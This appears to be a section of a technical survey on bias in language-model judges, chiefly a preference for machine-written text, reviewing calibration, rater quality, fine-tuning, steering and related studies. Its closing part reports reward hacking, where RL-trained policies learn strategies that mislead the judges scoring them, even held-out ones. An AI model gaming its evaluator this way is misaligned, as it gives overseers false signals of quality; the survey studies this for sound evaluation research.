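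Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, where each judge's own answers served as the answer key, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts replaced experts' verdicts. On MT-Bench, the gain came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, it was often much smaller and exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may correlate better with people, but the same formula applies to them.

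A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank systems in the wrong order if its scores aren't corrected. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, its errors could raise one system's score by 15 points and lower another's by 15, so only a difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order.

The savings can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could raise the limit from a factor of two to four. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict also helps a little. With Llama 3.1 405B's confidence as the score, the savings factor slightly exceeded two for a model only 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

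### Multicalibration with CaLLM

CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), uses human ratings to correct the judge's confidence in its verdict on each pair of texts. This is useful when each verdict has a consequence, as in choosing job applicants or accepting papers, because a corrected win rate doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree. Among all the pairs where it is 70% confident in the first text, people should prefer that text 70% of the time. A judge can meet this standard overall and still be biased, as in this invented example of 200 pairs:

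| First text | Pairs | Judge's confidence in the first text | People prefer the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 100 | 70% | 55% |
| Human-written | 100 | 70% | 85% |
| All | 200 | 70% | 70% |

The judge is too confident in the machine texts by 15 points and not confident enough in the human texts by the same amount. Multicalibration requires the confidence to be right within each group as well as overall. CaLLM defines the bias for a group g as the largest average error in any band of confidence, such as 60% to 80%:

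bias for g = max over bands I of |average of (Y − f) for pairs in g with f in I|

Here f is the judge's confidence in the first text, and Y is 1 if people prefer that text and 0 if they don't.

#### How the correction works

1. The judge compares each pair once and states its confidence that the first text is better.
2. A language model turns each text into a vector. CaLLM subtracts one vector from the other and reduces the result to between 4 and 32 numbers, which describe how the texts differ.
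3. A program called MCGrad receives these numbers, the judge's confidence and the human choices. It uses decision trees to find groups of pairs where the confidence is wrong, and adjusts it.
4. The trained program then corrects the confidence for new pairs. If the corrected value falls on the other side of 50%, the verdict changes.

The groups do not have to be defined in advance. For example, if judges overrate a certain style and the vectors capture that style, MCGrad can find the error even if no one has labeled the style. The vectors can come from a separate small model, so CaLLM also works with commercial judges whose internal data is not public.

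#### Results on five datasets

The main judge was Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The experiments trained CaLLM on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, keeping all pairs with the same prompt on the same side of the split. For each bias, the table gives the largest calibration error among the related groups, in percent, before and after the correction.

| Dataset | Pairs | Position | Length | Model family |
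|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 | 22.5 → 5.6 | – |
| ArenaExpl (chatbot votes) | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 2.6 |
| PPE (chatbot votes) | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 4.8 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 12.0 → 11.9 |

The median reductions are about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the datasets' labels, rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. CaLLM had the lowest length error on all five datasets, while AlpacaEval's length regression removed only a small part of the error on most of them. The regression does not use human choices, so some of CaLLM's advantage comes from having more information.

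Part of the improvement also comes from correcting general overconfidence. On ArenaExpl and PPE, the original errors for position and family are identical to two decimal places. The family groups include pairs where neither text comes from the judge's family, so these errors probably reflect a judge that was overconfident across all pairs. The 84% reduction in family error on ArenaExpl therefore does not show that favouritism fell by 84%.

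A few hundred ratings are enough for PPI but probably too few for this method. On MT-Bench, with 709 pairs, the family error fell by only 1%.

#### Naming a group

An evaluator who already suspects a bias can give CaLLM the relevant group labels, such as which text is longer. This lowered the length error from 5.6% to 2.8% on PKU and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE. Position labels lowered the position error on every dataset, by about a third on ArenaExpl and RewardBench. The gains from family labels were small.

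The labels help because the vectors may miss part of the pattern. CaLLM's bound on the remaining bias includes a term that multiplies the part of the judge's error that the vectors miss by the part of the pairs' group membership that they miss. This term is small if either part is small. Naming the group makes membership known exactly, which removes the term from the bound.

#### Authorship as a group

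Nearly all the texts in these experiments came from models, and none of the named groups separated human from machine text. To correct a preference for machine-written text, an evaluator would have to make authorship one of the groups and label each pair by whether the first text, the second, both or neither is machine-written. The calibration set would also need many human-rated pairs of one human-written and one machine-written text, because ratings of two chatbots' answers don't show how the judge treats human writing.

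Estimating the judge's average error to within 10 points takes about 100 human ratings for each group and confidence band. With five bands and two orders (machine text first or second), correcting for authorship alone requires about 1,000 ratings. Combining authorship with length or topic would take several times as many.

The labels also have to be available when the evaluation runs. They are easy to get for a benchmark with human reference texts, but not for student essays or job applications of unknown origin. The vectors might identify authorship without a label. They identified the model-family groups with a median accuracy of 98%, although that task may be easier. Text that a person wrote and a model edited is not clearly human-written or machine-written.

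Even with correct labels, a group correction is an average, so it can lower the judge's confidence in an excellent machine text because the judge usually overrates machine texts. Other differences in the vectors may limit this error, but human raters should still check close decisions that matter.

### Quality of the human ratings

All three corrections treat the human ratings as correct. If the raters are careless or share the judge's preference, the corrected result will have the same fault.

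#### Disagreement between raters

*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement among raters. If raters make random errors that average to zero, the estimate stays unbiased and only its margin of error grows. If there is no single right answer, the estimate describes the spread of the raters' opinions.

Raters' errors in choosing between two texts do not average to zero. If a careful reader would prefer the machine text in 40% of pairs, but each rater is wrong 20% of the time, raters will choose the machine text 44% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent raters lowers this to 42%. The errors also make the judge look less accurate. For the example judge, a + b − 1 falls from 0.33 to 0.19, which nearly doubles the error that the correction adds.

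The evaluator should decide in advance what to estimate. To find out how often an average reader prefers the machine text, it is usually best to have one rater per pair and as many pairs as possible, and to have several raters judge a subset to measure agreement. If the aim is a considered verdict on each pair, several raters should judge every pair.

The choice of raters affects the result too. *EuroExec* (2026), which evaluates language models on executive decisions, points out that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. A few people with strong tastes can dominate a calibration set. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, 300 ratings from five people carry about as much information as 76 independent ones, while 300 from thirty people carry about as much as 207. The confidence interval should account for this correlation, for example by bootstrapping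 over raters as well as texts.

#### Raters who prefer polished text

People can like fluent wording and tidy formatting for their own sake, especially when they read quickly. Suppose a judge picks the machine text in 70% of pairs where the human text is equally good, and hurried raters pick it in 60%. Correcting the judge to match these raters perfectly would lower its rate to 60%, still 10 points above the 50% expected without a preference.

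*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting judges for length helped when the reference labels did not share the judge's length preference and hurt when they did. In SummEval, a set of machine summaries scored by humans, raters gave longer summaries higher scores, and the correction lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The longer summaries may be better, but human scores alone can't show whether raters valued the extra content or just the length.

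Giving raters specific questions and enough time to read carefully should reduce the effect of polish on their ratings. Subject experts are more likely to notice mistakes in fluent text. If experts are too expensive to rate the whole calibration set, they can rate part of it. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including crowdworkers, so researchers can use a few expert ratings to correct many cheaper ones.

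#### Raters who use AI

A rater paid per item can paste both texts into a chatbot and submit its choice. The calibration set then contains the preference it is supposed to correct. If people prefer the machine text in 40% of pairs, but 30% of the ratings come from a chatbot that picks it 70% of the time, the measured preference will be 49%. The judge will also seem more accurate than it is, because its errors match the chatbot's.

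High agreement between raters does not rule out chatbot use, since raters who use similar chatbots will agree with each other. Paying raters by the hour and supervising them reduce the temptation to use one. Unusually fast answers to long texts are a warning sign.

#### Checking the raters

Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked the human ratings used in their regression. They removed any rater who repeatedly failed attention checks, and other raters redid that person's work. They also had a more experienced team rate 210 randomly chosen answers. The regular raters agreed with that team 91% of the time on average, and at least 84% of the time on each of the six qualities.

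These checks catch carelessness and misunderstood instructions, but they can miss a preference that both teams share, or copying from a chatbot that does well on the test items. A more sensitive test would include pairs where experts agree that the human text is better but common chatbots pick the machine text. A careful rater should get most of these right, and someone who guesses should get about half. A rater who gets nearly all of them wrong but does well on other pairs is probably copying a chatbot or shares its taste, and either way their ratings cannot correct the judge.

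## Fine-tuning a judge to reduce its bias

Fine-tuning trains a judge further on examples of good verdicts, so it changes the judge rather than its inputs or results. In principle, a retrained judge could stop favouring machine text altogether. However, it learns whatever patterns best predict the verdicts in its training examples, including the biases of whoever wrote those verdicts.

### How a preference enters through the labels

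Each training example usually consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, often with written feedback that explains the choice. A generative judge learns to write the feedback and the verdict. A reward model, the kind of judge that developers often use to train chatbots, learns to give each text a score. Its usual loss function is

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function used in the length regression. Suppose the training set contains pairs of equally good human and machine texts, and the labeller picks the machine text in 70% of them. The average loss is then lowest when machine texts score log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than human ones. More examples with the same labels only make the judge copy this preference more exactly.

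### Teacher preference bias

Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a stronger model, called the teacher, write the labels and feedback used to train a smaller judge. If the teacher favours its own writing, the judge can learn to favour the teacher's writing too. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher preference bias.

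They trained Mistral 7B as a judge on two public datasets, AutoJ-pairwise (about 3,400 pairs) and 2,000 pairs sampled from Preference Collection. GPT-4 was the teacher in one version and GPT-3.5 in the other. They tested for bias on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a bad response and another model had written a better one. The table gives the share of these pairs that the judge got right.

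| Training set | Pairs used | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | All | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| AutoJ-pairwise | Both teachers chose the same label | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection | Both teachers chose the same label | 32.0% | 24.7% |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral chose the better response 32.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the bad responses look appealing. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's verdicts lowered its accuracy to 18.2% on the first dataset. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem, since judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human votes on MT-Bench more often than those trained on GPT-3.5's.

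The judge taught by GPT-4 did worse even when both teachers chose the same labels and only their feedback differed. GPT-4's feedback tended to praise citations, detail and depth, which are typical of its own responses. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the labels also contribute, because identical labels narrowed the gap from 8.7 points to 5.0 on AutoJ-pairwise. But on Preference Collection the gap widened from 6.1 points to 7.3, so the evidence is stronger for the feedback than for the labels.

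The teacher's preference for its own text may not fully explain the judge's drop in performance. The judge also lost 5 points on AutoJ-pairwise when GPT-3.5 was its teacher, although GPT-3.5 wrote none of the bad responses. If GPT-3.5 shares some of GPT-4's preferences, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the teacher removes only part of the bias.

#### An assistant model as a check on the teacher

Liu, Li and colleagues propose a remedy, AGDe-Judge, which adds an assistant model that does not favour the teacher's text. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B as the assistant.

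1. The assistant labels the same pairs as GPT-4.
2. A separate Llama 2 model learns from 1,000 pairs on which GPT-4 and the assistant agree. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable.
3. A script uses this model to compute a margin for every pair and drops the pairs with a small margin, since their labels are the least reliable.
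4. The assistant lists the severe flaws in both responses and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to take account of them.
5. The judge trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten feedback.

The margin in the third step is

t = log[M(better)/M₀(better)] − log[M(worse)/M₀(worse)]

where M₀ and M are the probabilities that the Llama model gives a response before and after its training. The table shows results for judges trained on AutoJ-pairwise. The last column is the average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks.

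| Source of labels and feedback | Bias test | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 39.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4, with Qwen2.5 7B as assistant | 37.3% | 77.1% |

The method improved both bias and accuracy, but even the best judge still picked GPT-4's bad response in 61% of pairs. Using Qwen as the only teacher did almost as well on the bias test, so in that case the extra steps mainly improved accuracy. The result depends heavily on the cutoff for the margin. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the score on the bias test, where higher is better, was 39.1% at a cutoff of 5, but 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10. Liu, Li and colleagues compared the cutoffs on the same tests they report, which may make the best cutoff look better than it would on new data.

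These experiments compared machine-written texts with each other. An assistant that doesn't particularly favor GPT-4's text can still favor machine text in general. If it does, checking for agreement would keep the pairs in which both models wrongly reject the human text.

### Pairs in which the attractive text is worse

Another approach is to train the judge on counterexamples to its bias. For *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 pairs of responses in which the worse one has a serious fault but an appealing style. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 altered the instruction slightly and answered the altered version, producing a polished response to the wrong question. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or an omission. The good responses came from a weaker model or from existing datasets. Park and colleagues then discarded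 the pairs that two fairly weak judges already got right.

They added these pairs to 268,000 ordinary ones, so the counterexamples made up only 3% of the training data for a judge based on Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary pairs only | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalBiasBench (six kinds of bias) | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |
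| LLMBar, natural pairs | 75.0% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 64.9% | 79.5% | 89.0% |

The improvement on MT-Bench and the natural pairs matters most because those tests don't use deliberately misleading responses. EvalBiasBench has only 80 cases, which Park and colleagues selected or wrote themselves.

The results for a reward model were less consistent. Its accuracy on pairs that test for length bias doubled from 41% to 82%, but on pairs that test for a preference for familiar facts it fell from 92% to 58%, a figure based on only 24 verdicts. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7% for difficult chat pairs and fell from 99.4% to 97.2% for easier ones.

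Park and colleagues warn that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using it only alongside other data. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the worse responses in their pairs, so a judge could do well by rejecting anything that sounds like GPT-4, without looking for the fault. They acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. Using the same method to reduce a preference for machine-written text would mean pairing good human texts with flawed machine texts, and the judge might learn to mark down all machine text.

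### Training against twelve biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built both a test, JudgeBiasBench, and a training method for twelve biases, including length, formatting, confident tone, flattery, position and apparent majority opinion. The test starts from pairs with human labels. For the biases of style, a model rewrites both responses so that the worse one gains the attractive feature and the better one loses it. A second model then removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which response is better. The main measure is

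bias sensitivity = (verdicts that go from right to wrong) / (verdicts that were right originally)

Sensitivity counts only verdicts that the judge originally got right, so it separates bias from inability to judge the pair. Among 18 existing judges, it ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, an older fine-tuned judge. Accuracy predicted sensitivity poorly. Two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B both got about 83% of the original pairs right, but their sensitivities were 11.4% and 23.3%.

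GPT-4o writes extra bad responses that contain subtle errors and display one of the attractive features, then rechecks them, which removes 11.9%. A reward model is trained to score the good response above the original bad one and all the extra ones simultaneously. A generative judge is first trained to imitate a small number of GPT-4o's explanations, then trained with reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted reply.

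The table compares this training with training on ordinary pairs and on OffsetBias. The last column is the average accuracy on four outside benchmarks (RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench).

| Judge | Training data | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, generative | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
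| | OffsetBias | 20.5% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 63.6% |
| | Twelve biases | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 72.9% |
| | OffsetBias | 29.6% | 77.4% | 60.9% | 73.5% |
| | Twelve biases | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 72.4% |
| | OffsetBias | 27.7% | 78.4% | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| | Twelve biases | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 72.4% |

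The new training cut sensitivity by half to two thirds compared with training on ordinary pairs. It reduced average accuracy only slightly, but accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 3 to 4 points for all three judges. The comparison with OffsetBias favours the new method because the new method's training data cover the same twelve biases as the test.

#### Signs of overcorrection

A judge that ignores the added features should do about equally well on the original and altered pairs. All 18 existing judges did worse on the altered pairs, but the three that Zhou and colleagues retrained did 5 to 6.5 points better on them than on the originals. In the style tests, the attractive feature is always in the worse response, so a judge can gain accuracy by penalizing that feature. The retrained judges have most likely learned to do this, which would mean they now have the opposite bias. The filtering may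 also have left altered pairs that are easier to judge, but that should have helped the 18 existing judges too.

A judge that penalizes the feature scores very well on bias sensitivity, so this metric cannot reveal the problem. A fair test would also include pairs in which the better response has the feature, and count how often the judge rejects that response.

Using more of the special pairs gives worse results. With one special pair for every four ordinary pairs, the generative judge's sensitivity was 10.8%. With equal numbers, it was 11.9%, and average accuracy on the outside benchmarks dropped from 62.4% to 58.2%.

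Most of the reduction in sensitivity came from the data. For the Qwen reward model, adding the special pairs under a conventional loss function lowered sensitivity from 33.3% to 14.4%, and the new loss function lowered it only a little further, to 12.2%. The conventional version was also slightly more accurate on the outside benchmarks (73.7% against 73.0%), so it may be the better choice for someone who wants a simple setup.

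None of the twelve biases concerns whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Length, formatting and confident tone often differ between human and machine text, so training a judge not to be swayed by them may indirectly weaken a preference for machine text, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

### Training judges to agree with each other

Genii trains judges without human labels. One judge in a group of models acts as a client, others act as servers, and the client learns to give verdicts consistent with the group's. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that this reduces self-preference and produces more accurate judges than training on labelled verdicts, even when the servers are weaker than the client. In the 2025 version, they describe the accuracy as comparable or better and add that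 the method also works for groups from a single model family. Prompting a small judge to look for bias in its own verdicts sometimes made it less accurate.

Polling can correct a judge that favours its own text, because the other judges in the group don't share that preference. Like UDA's consensus, it can't correct a preference that all the judges share. Training on a majority vote could even strengthen a shared preference, because the majority can pick the machine text more often than any single judge does. Genii is therefore more useful for ranking models against each other than for comparing them with human writers.

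### Judges trained on human choices between human texts

A judge can avoid machine labels by learning from people's choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) does this for creative writing, using stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The training set has 43,827 pairs of stories, all from before 2023 and mostly from 2014 to 2022, so very few can be machine-written. The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards.

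Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and they dropped pairs whose vote totals differed by less than 25%. The winning story also had to be the later one, because the earlier story had more time to collect votes. Finally, because the winner was longer in 65% of the pairs, they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This selection mattered more than the amount of data. A small judge trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached only 65% accuracy. One trained on over a million pairs without length balancing reached 70% and usually chose the longer story.

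The best trained judge, a reward model based on Llama 8B, agreed with the votes in 78% of test pairs. Among the untrained judges, Llama 3.1 8B agreed in 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, in 73%. Training a generative judge to explain its reasoning before judging lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%.

Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on machine text only by comparing machine-written stories with each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. In a study with 46 crowdworkers, people preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance. Some of what the reward model learned therefore carries over to machine-written stories, but the margin is modest for a comparison between the best and worst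 of a large set.

The experiment does not show how the judge would treat a human story and a machine story of equal quality. Training on human text alone does not determine this either. Suppose the judge's score is the story's quality plus a bonus α for machine text. When both stories in a pair are human-written, neither gets the bonus, so α has no effect on the loss and training does not directly change it. The bonus can still change if the features behind it, such as smooth phrasing, also vary among human stories. Training the preference away directly requires human-labeled pairs of one human text and one machine text.

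### Steering the judge's internal activations

A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed vector to one layer's activations while the judge is running, without changing the model's weights. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen et al., 2025) used steering to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B when it compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's.

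Three other models voted on which summary was better, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. This gave three groups of pairs: those in which Llama wrongly preferred its own summary, those in which it rightly preferred its own, and those in which it rightly preferred GPT-3.5's. Barzdukas and colleagues built one steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts, and another by using gradient descent to find a vector that makes the unbiased verdict more probable.

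The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's verdict when the prompt did not reveal who wrote the summaries. A good method has a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two. DPO here means fine-tuning the judge on the correct answers for all three groups.

| Method | Wrongly preferred its own | Rightly preferred its own | Rightly preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
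| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, gradient descent | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering corrected 97% of the biased verdicts but spoiled many good ones. The average-difference vector reversed almost every verdict in favour of the judge's own summary, right or wrong, so it mostly replaced self-preference with a preference for the competitor. With 100 pairs in each group, it would correct 97 verdicts and spoil 110. The gradient-descent vector would correct 97 and spoil 97. DPO would correct 49 and spoil 19, for a net gain of 30. DPO's result may be too favourable if the judge was tested on the same pairs it was trained on.

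The gradient-descent vector corrected just 23% of the biased verdicts when the prompt labelled the judge's own summary as its own, so a vector's effect can also change with the prompt. A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference corrected none.

The experiment treated the three models' verdicts as correct, but human raters agreed with them in only 43.8% of the pairs where Llama had supposedly been biased, compared with 80.2% of pairs overall. Many of the verdicts that steering "corrected" may therefore have been right already. Models wrote all the summaries, so the experiment provides no evidence about human-written text. Steering is an interesting research method, but it isn't reliable enough to use in an evaluation.

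### Retraining or correcting afterwards

The choice depends mainly on the data and on access to the judge.

| | Retraining | Steering | Correcting with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Thousands of labelled pairs or more | A smaller set of labelled verdicts | A few hundred ratings for an average, thousands for single verdicts |
| Access | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | The activations | The judge's verdicts |
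| New evaluations | The same judge serves for similar texts | The vector needs retesting with each prompt | Usually needs new ratings |
| Main risk | Learning the labeller's bias or the opposite one | Reversing correct verdicts | Ratings that are biased or out of date |

For a single evaluation with a commercial judge, correcting the result is easier than retraining the judge. Retraining makes more sense when the same kind of text comes up repeatedly and each verdict matters. Small models need only a modest amount of computing to retrain. Fein and colleagues needed between three hours and a day on eight graphics processors.

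Retraining also reduces the number of human ratings needed for a later error-rate correction. Bringing the biased judge from the earlier example to 80% agreement with people in both directions would cut that number by almost three quarters. The ratings must come from pairs that were not used in training, because the judge will make fewer mistakes on its training pairs.

#### Choosing training pairs without overcorrecting

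A training set meant to reduce a judge's preference for machine-written text should include pairs where the human text is better and pairs where the machine text is better, all carefully labeled by people. If one kind of text nearly always wins, the judge can predict the label from authorship instead of quality.

Discarding pairs after labelling is a bad way to balance the set, because the judge will learn to prefer human text. Suppose people prefer the machine text in 75% of the labelled pairs, and the developer discards two thirds of the pairs the machine text won, so that each kind of text wins half of the remaining pairs. Among pairs of equal quality, where each kind used to win half the time, the human text now wins 75% of the time. It is better to choose the texts before labelling so that the raters split about evenly, for example by recruiting stronger writers.

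After training, the evaluator should measure the quality-adjusted gap again on new matched pairs, including texts by models and human writers absent from the training data. A gap near zero with higher accuracy in both directions means the training worked. A clearly negative gap means the judge now underrates machine text, and the next training run should use fewer counterexamples.

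## How each remedy holds up when texts are optimized against the judge

Most of the tests so far used texts that nobody had adapted to the judge. In practice, developers often adapt texts by using the judge's score to decide which prompt, draft or model to keep. Features that raise the score then become more common whether or not they improve the text, and a remedy that works on ordinary texts can stop working. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

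### Levels of pressure

Optimization against a judge ranges from a few edits to weeks of training.

- With no pressure, the writer produces a text without seeing any scores. Most of the measurements in the earlier sections are of this kind.
- In prompt tuning, a developer tries several instructions for the writing model and keeps the one that scores best. MDIA's developers did something similar when they gave their system a target length.
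- In best-of-n selection, the model writes n drafts and the judge picks one.
- In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores change the model's weights over hundreds or thousands of steps. The model can end up writing texts that it would almost never have produced before.

Selecting among drafts can only favor text the model already writes. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus an unrelated bias, both normally distributed across drafts, with standard deviations of 1 point for quality and 0.5 for bias. The best-scoring of 16 drafts then scores about 2 points above the average draft, with 1.6 points coming from quality and 0.4 from bias. Reinforcement learning can change what the model writes, so the bias in the score can keep growing after quality stops improving.

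### Why a correction fitted on ordinary texts can fail

A correction removes only the biases that someone has measured. If a regression subtracts the effect of length, padding no longer raises the corrected score, and training instead favours other features that the judge overrates. These features may be so rare in ordinary texts that the correction appeared complete when the evaluator tested it.

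Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the process by giving a judge a known bias. Qwen3.5 27B scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge based on the same model added a bonus for one irrelevant feature:

training score = clean score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues tested four features: a set of words, a tone, a layout, and praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3 4B with each feature on each of two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the training score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. They suspect that in the other two the feature was too rare for the model to discover during training.

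Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began sooner when the feature was relatively more common in good answers. In the three early cases (steps 68 to 116), the odds of seeing the feature were about the same in good and bad answers. In the two latest cases (steps 460 and 478), the odds were only a little over half as high in good answers as in bad ones. There were only six runs, but the pattern matters for machine-text preference because fluent, orderly prose often accompanies a good answer, so training would probably start to exaggerate it early.

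On HealthBench, the model trained on the clean score reached 47.4, while the one trained with a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. The damage was easy to miss on a general benchmark, since some of the other affected models scored about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark that uses a language model as its judge.

### The study of reasoning judges

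*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. The experiment involved three groups of models.

1. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It reasoned at length and scored each text from 0 to 9, and its scores stood in for true quality.
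2. The trained judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which learned from about 164,000 examples scored by the gold-standard judge. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to its own.
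3. The policies, the usual name for models trained by reinforcement learning, were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For each instruction, a policy wrote eight responses, and training made those that the judge scored above the group's average more likely.

Training used about 117,000 instructions and lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. At intervals, the judge used in training and the gold-standard judge both scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new instructions.

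#### Scores during training

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them. The gold-standard judge's scores rose at first and then fell for every policy. Training with a larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

In training with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard judge's scores rose along with the training judge's. The increase was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that the policy consistently used one strategy to mislead the judge instead of carrying out the instruction. The gold-standard judge also gave these responses high scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

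The table compares several versions of the judge. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the trained judge and the gold-standard judge on ordinary texts.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on ordinary texts | Gold-standard judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
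| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 0.799 | Fell more than with medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 0.860 | Higher than with low effort |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement on ordinary texts is a poor predictor of what happens in training. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge, yet the scores of policies trained against it moved in the opposite direction. Reasoning effort made a large difference. The 8B judge wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

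The imitation stage may explain why the gold-standard judge failed too. A judge that copies another judge's reasoning can also copy its weaknesses, and a text that misleads the copy will then mislead the original. Without that stage, the policies misled only the judge that trained them. A judge that supplied the imitation data is therefore a poor held-out judge, even if it scored no texts during the optimization.

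#### Results on Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues also tested the Llama policies on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%), both far larger or more capable models. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult questions.

A second Llama policy, trained with an 8B judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult questions, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's o3. The Llama policy also relied on misleading the judge. So a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B had learned to mislead much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, which played no part in its training. The two Qwen policies trained with single-text scores did not score as high.

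OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so these results don't show whether the outputs would mislead a judge from another developer. Both judges date from 2025, and later ones may be harder to mislead. The study also relied on its authors' reading of the responses, without separate human raters.

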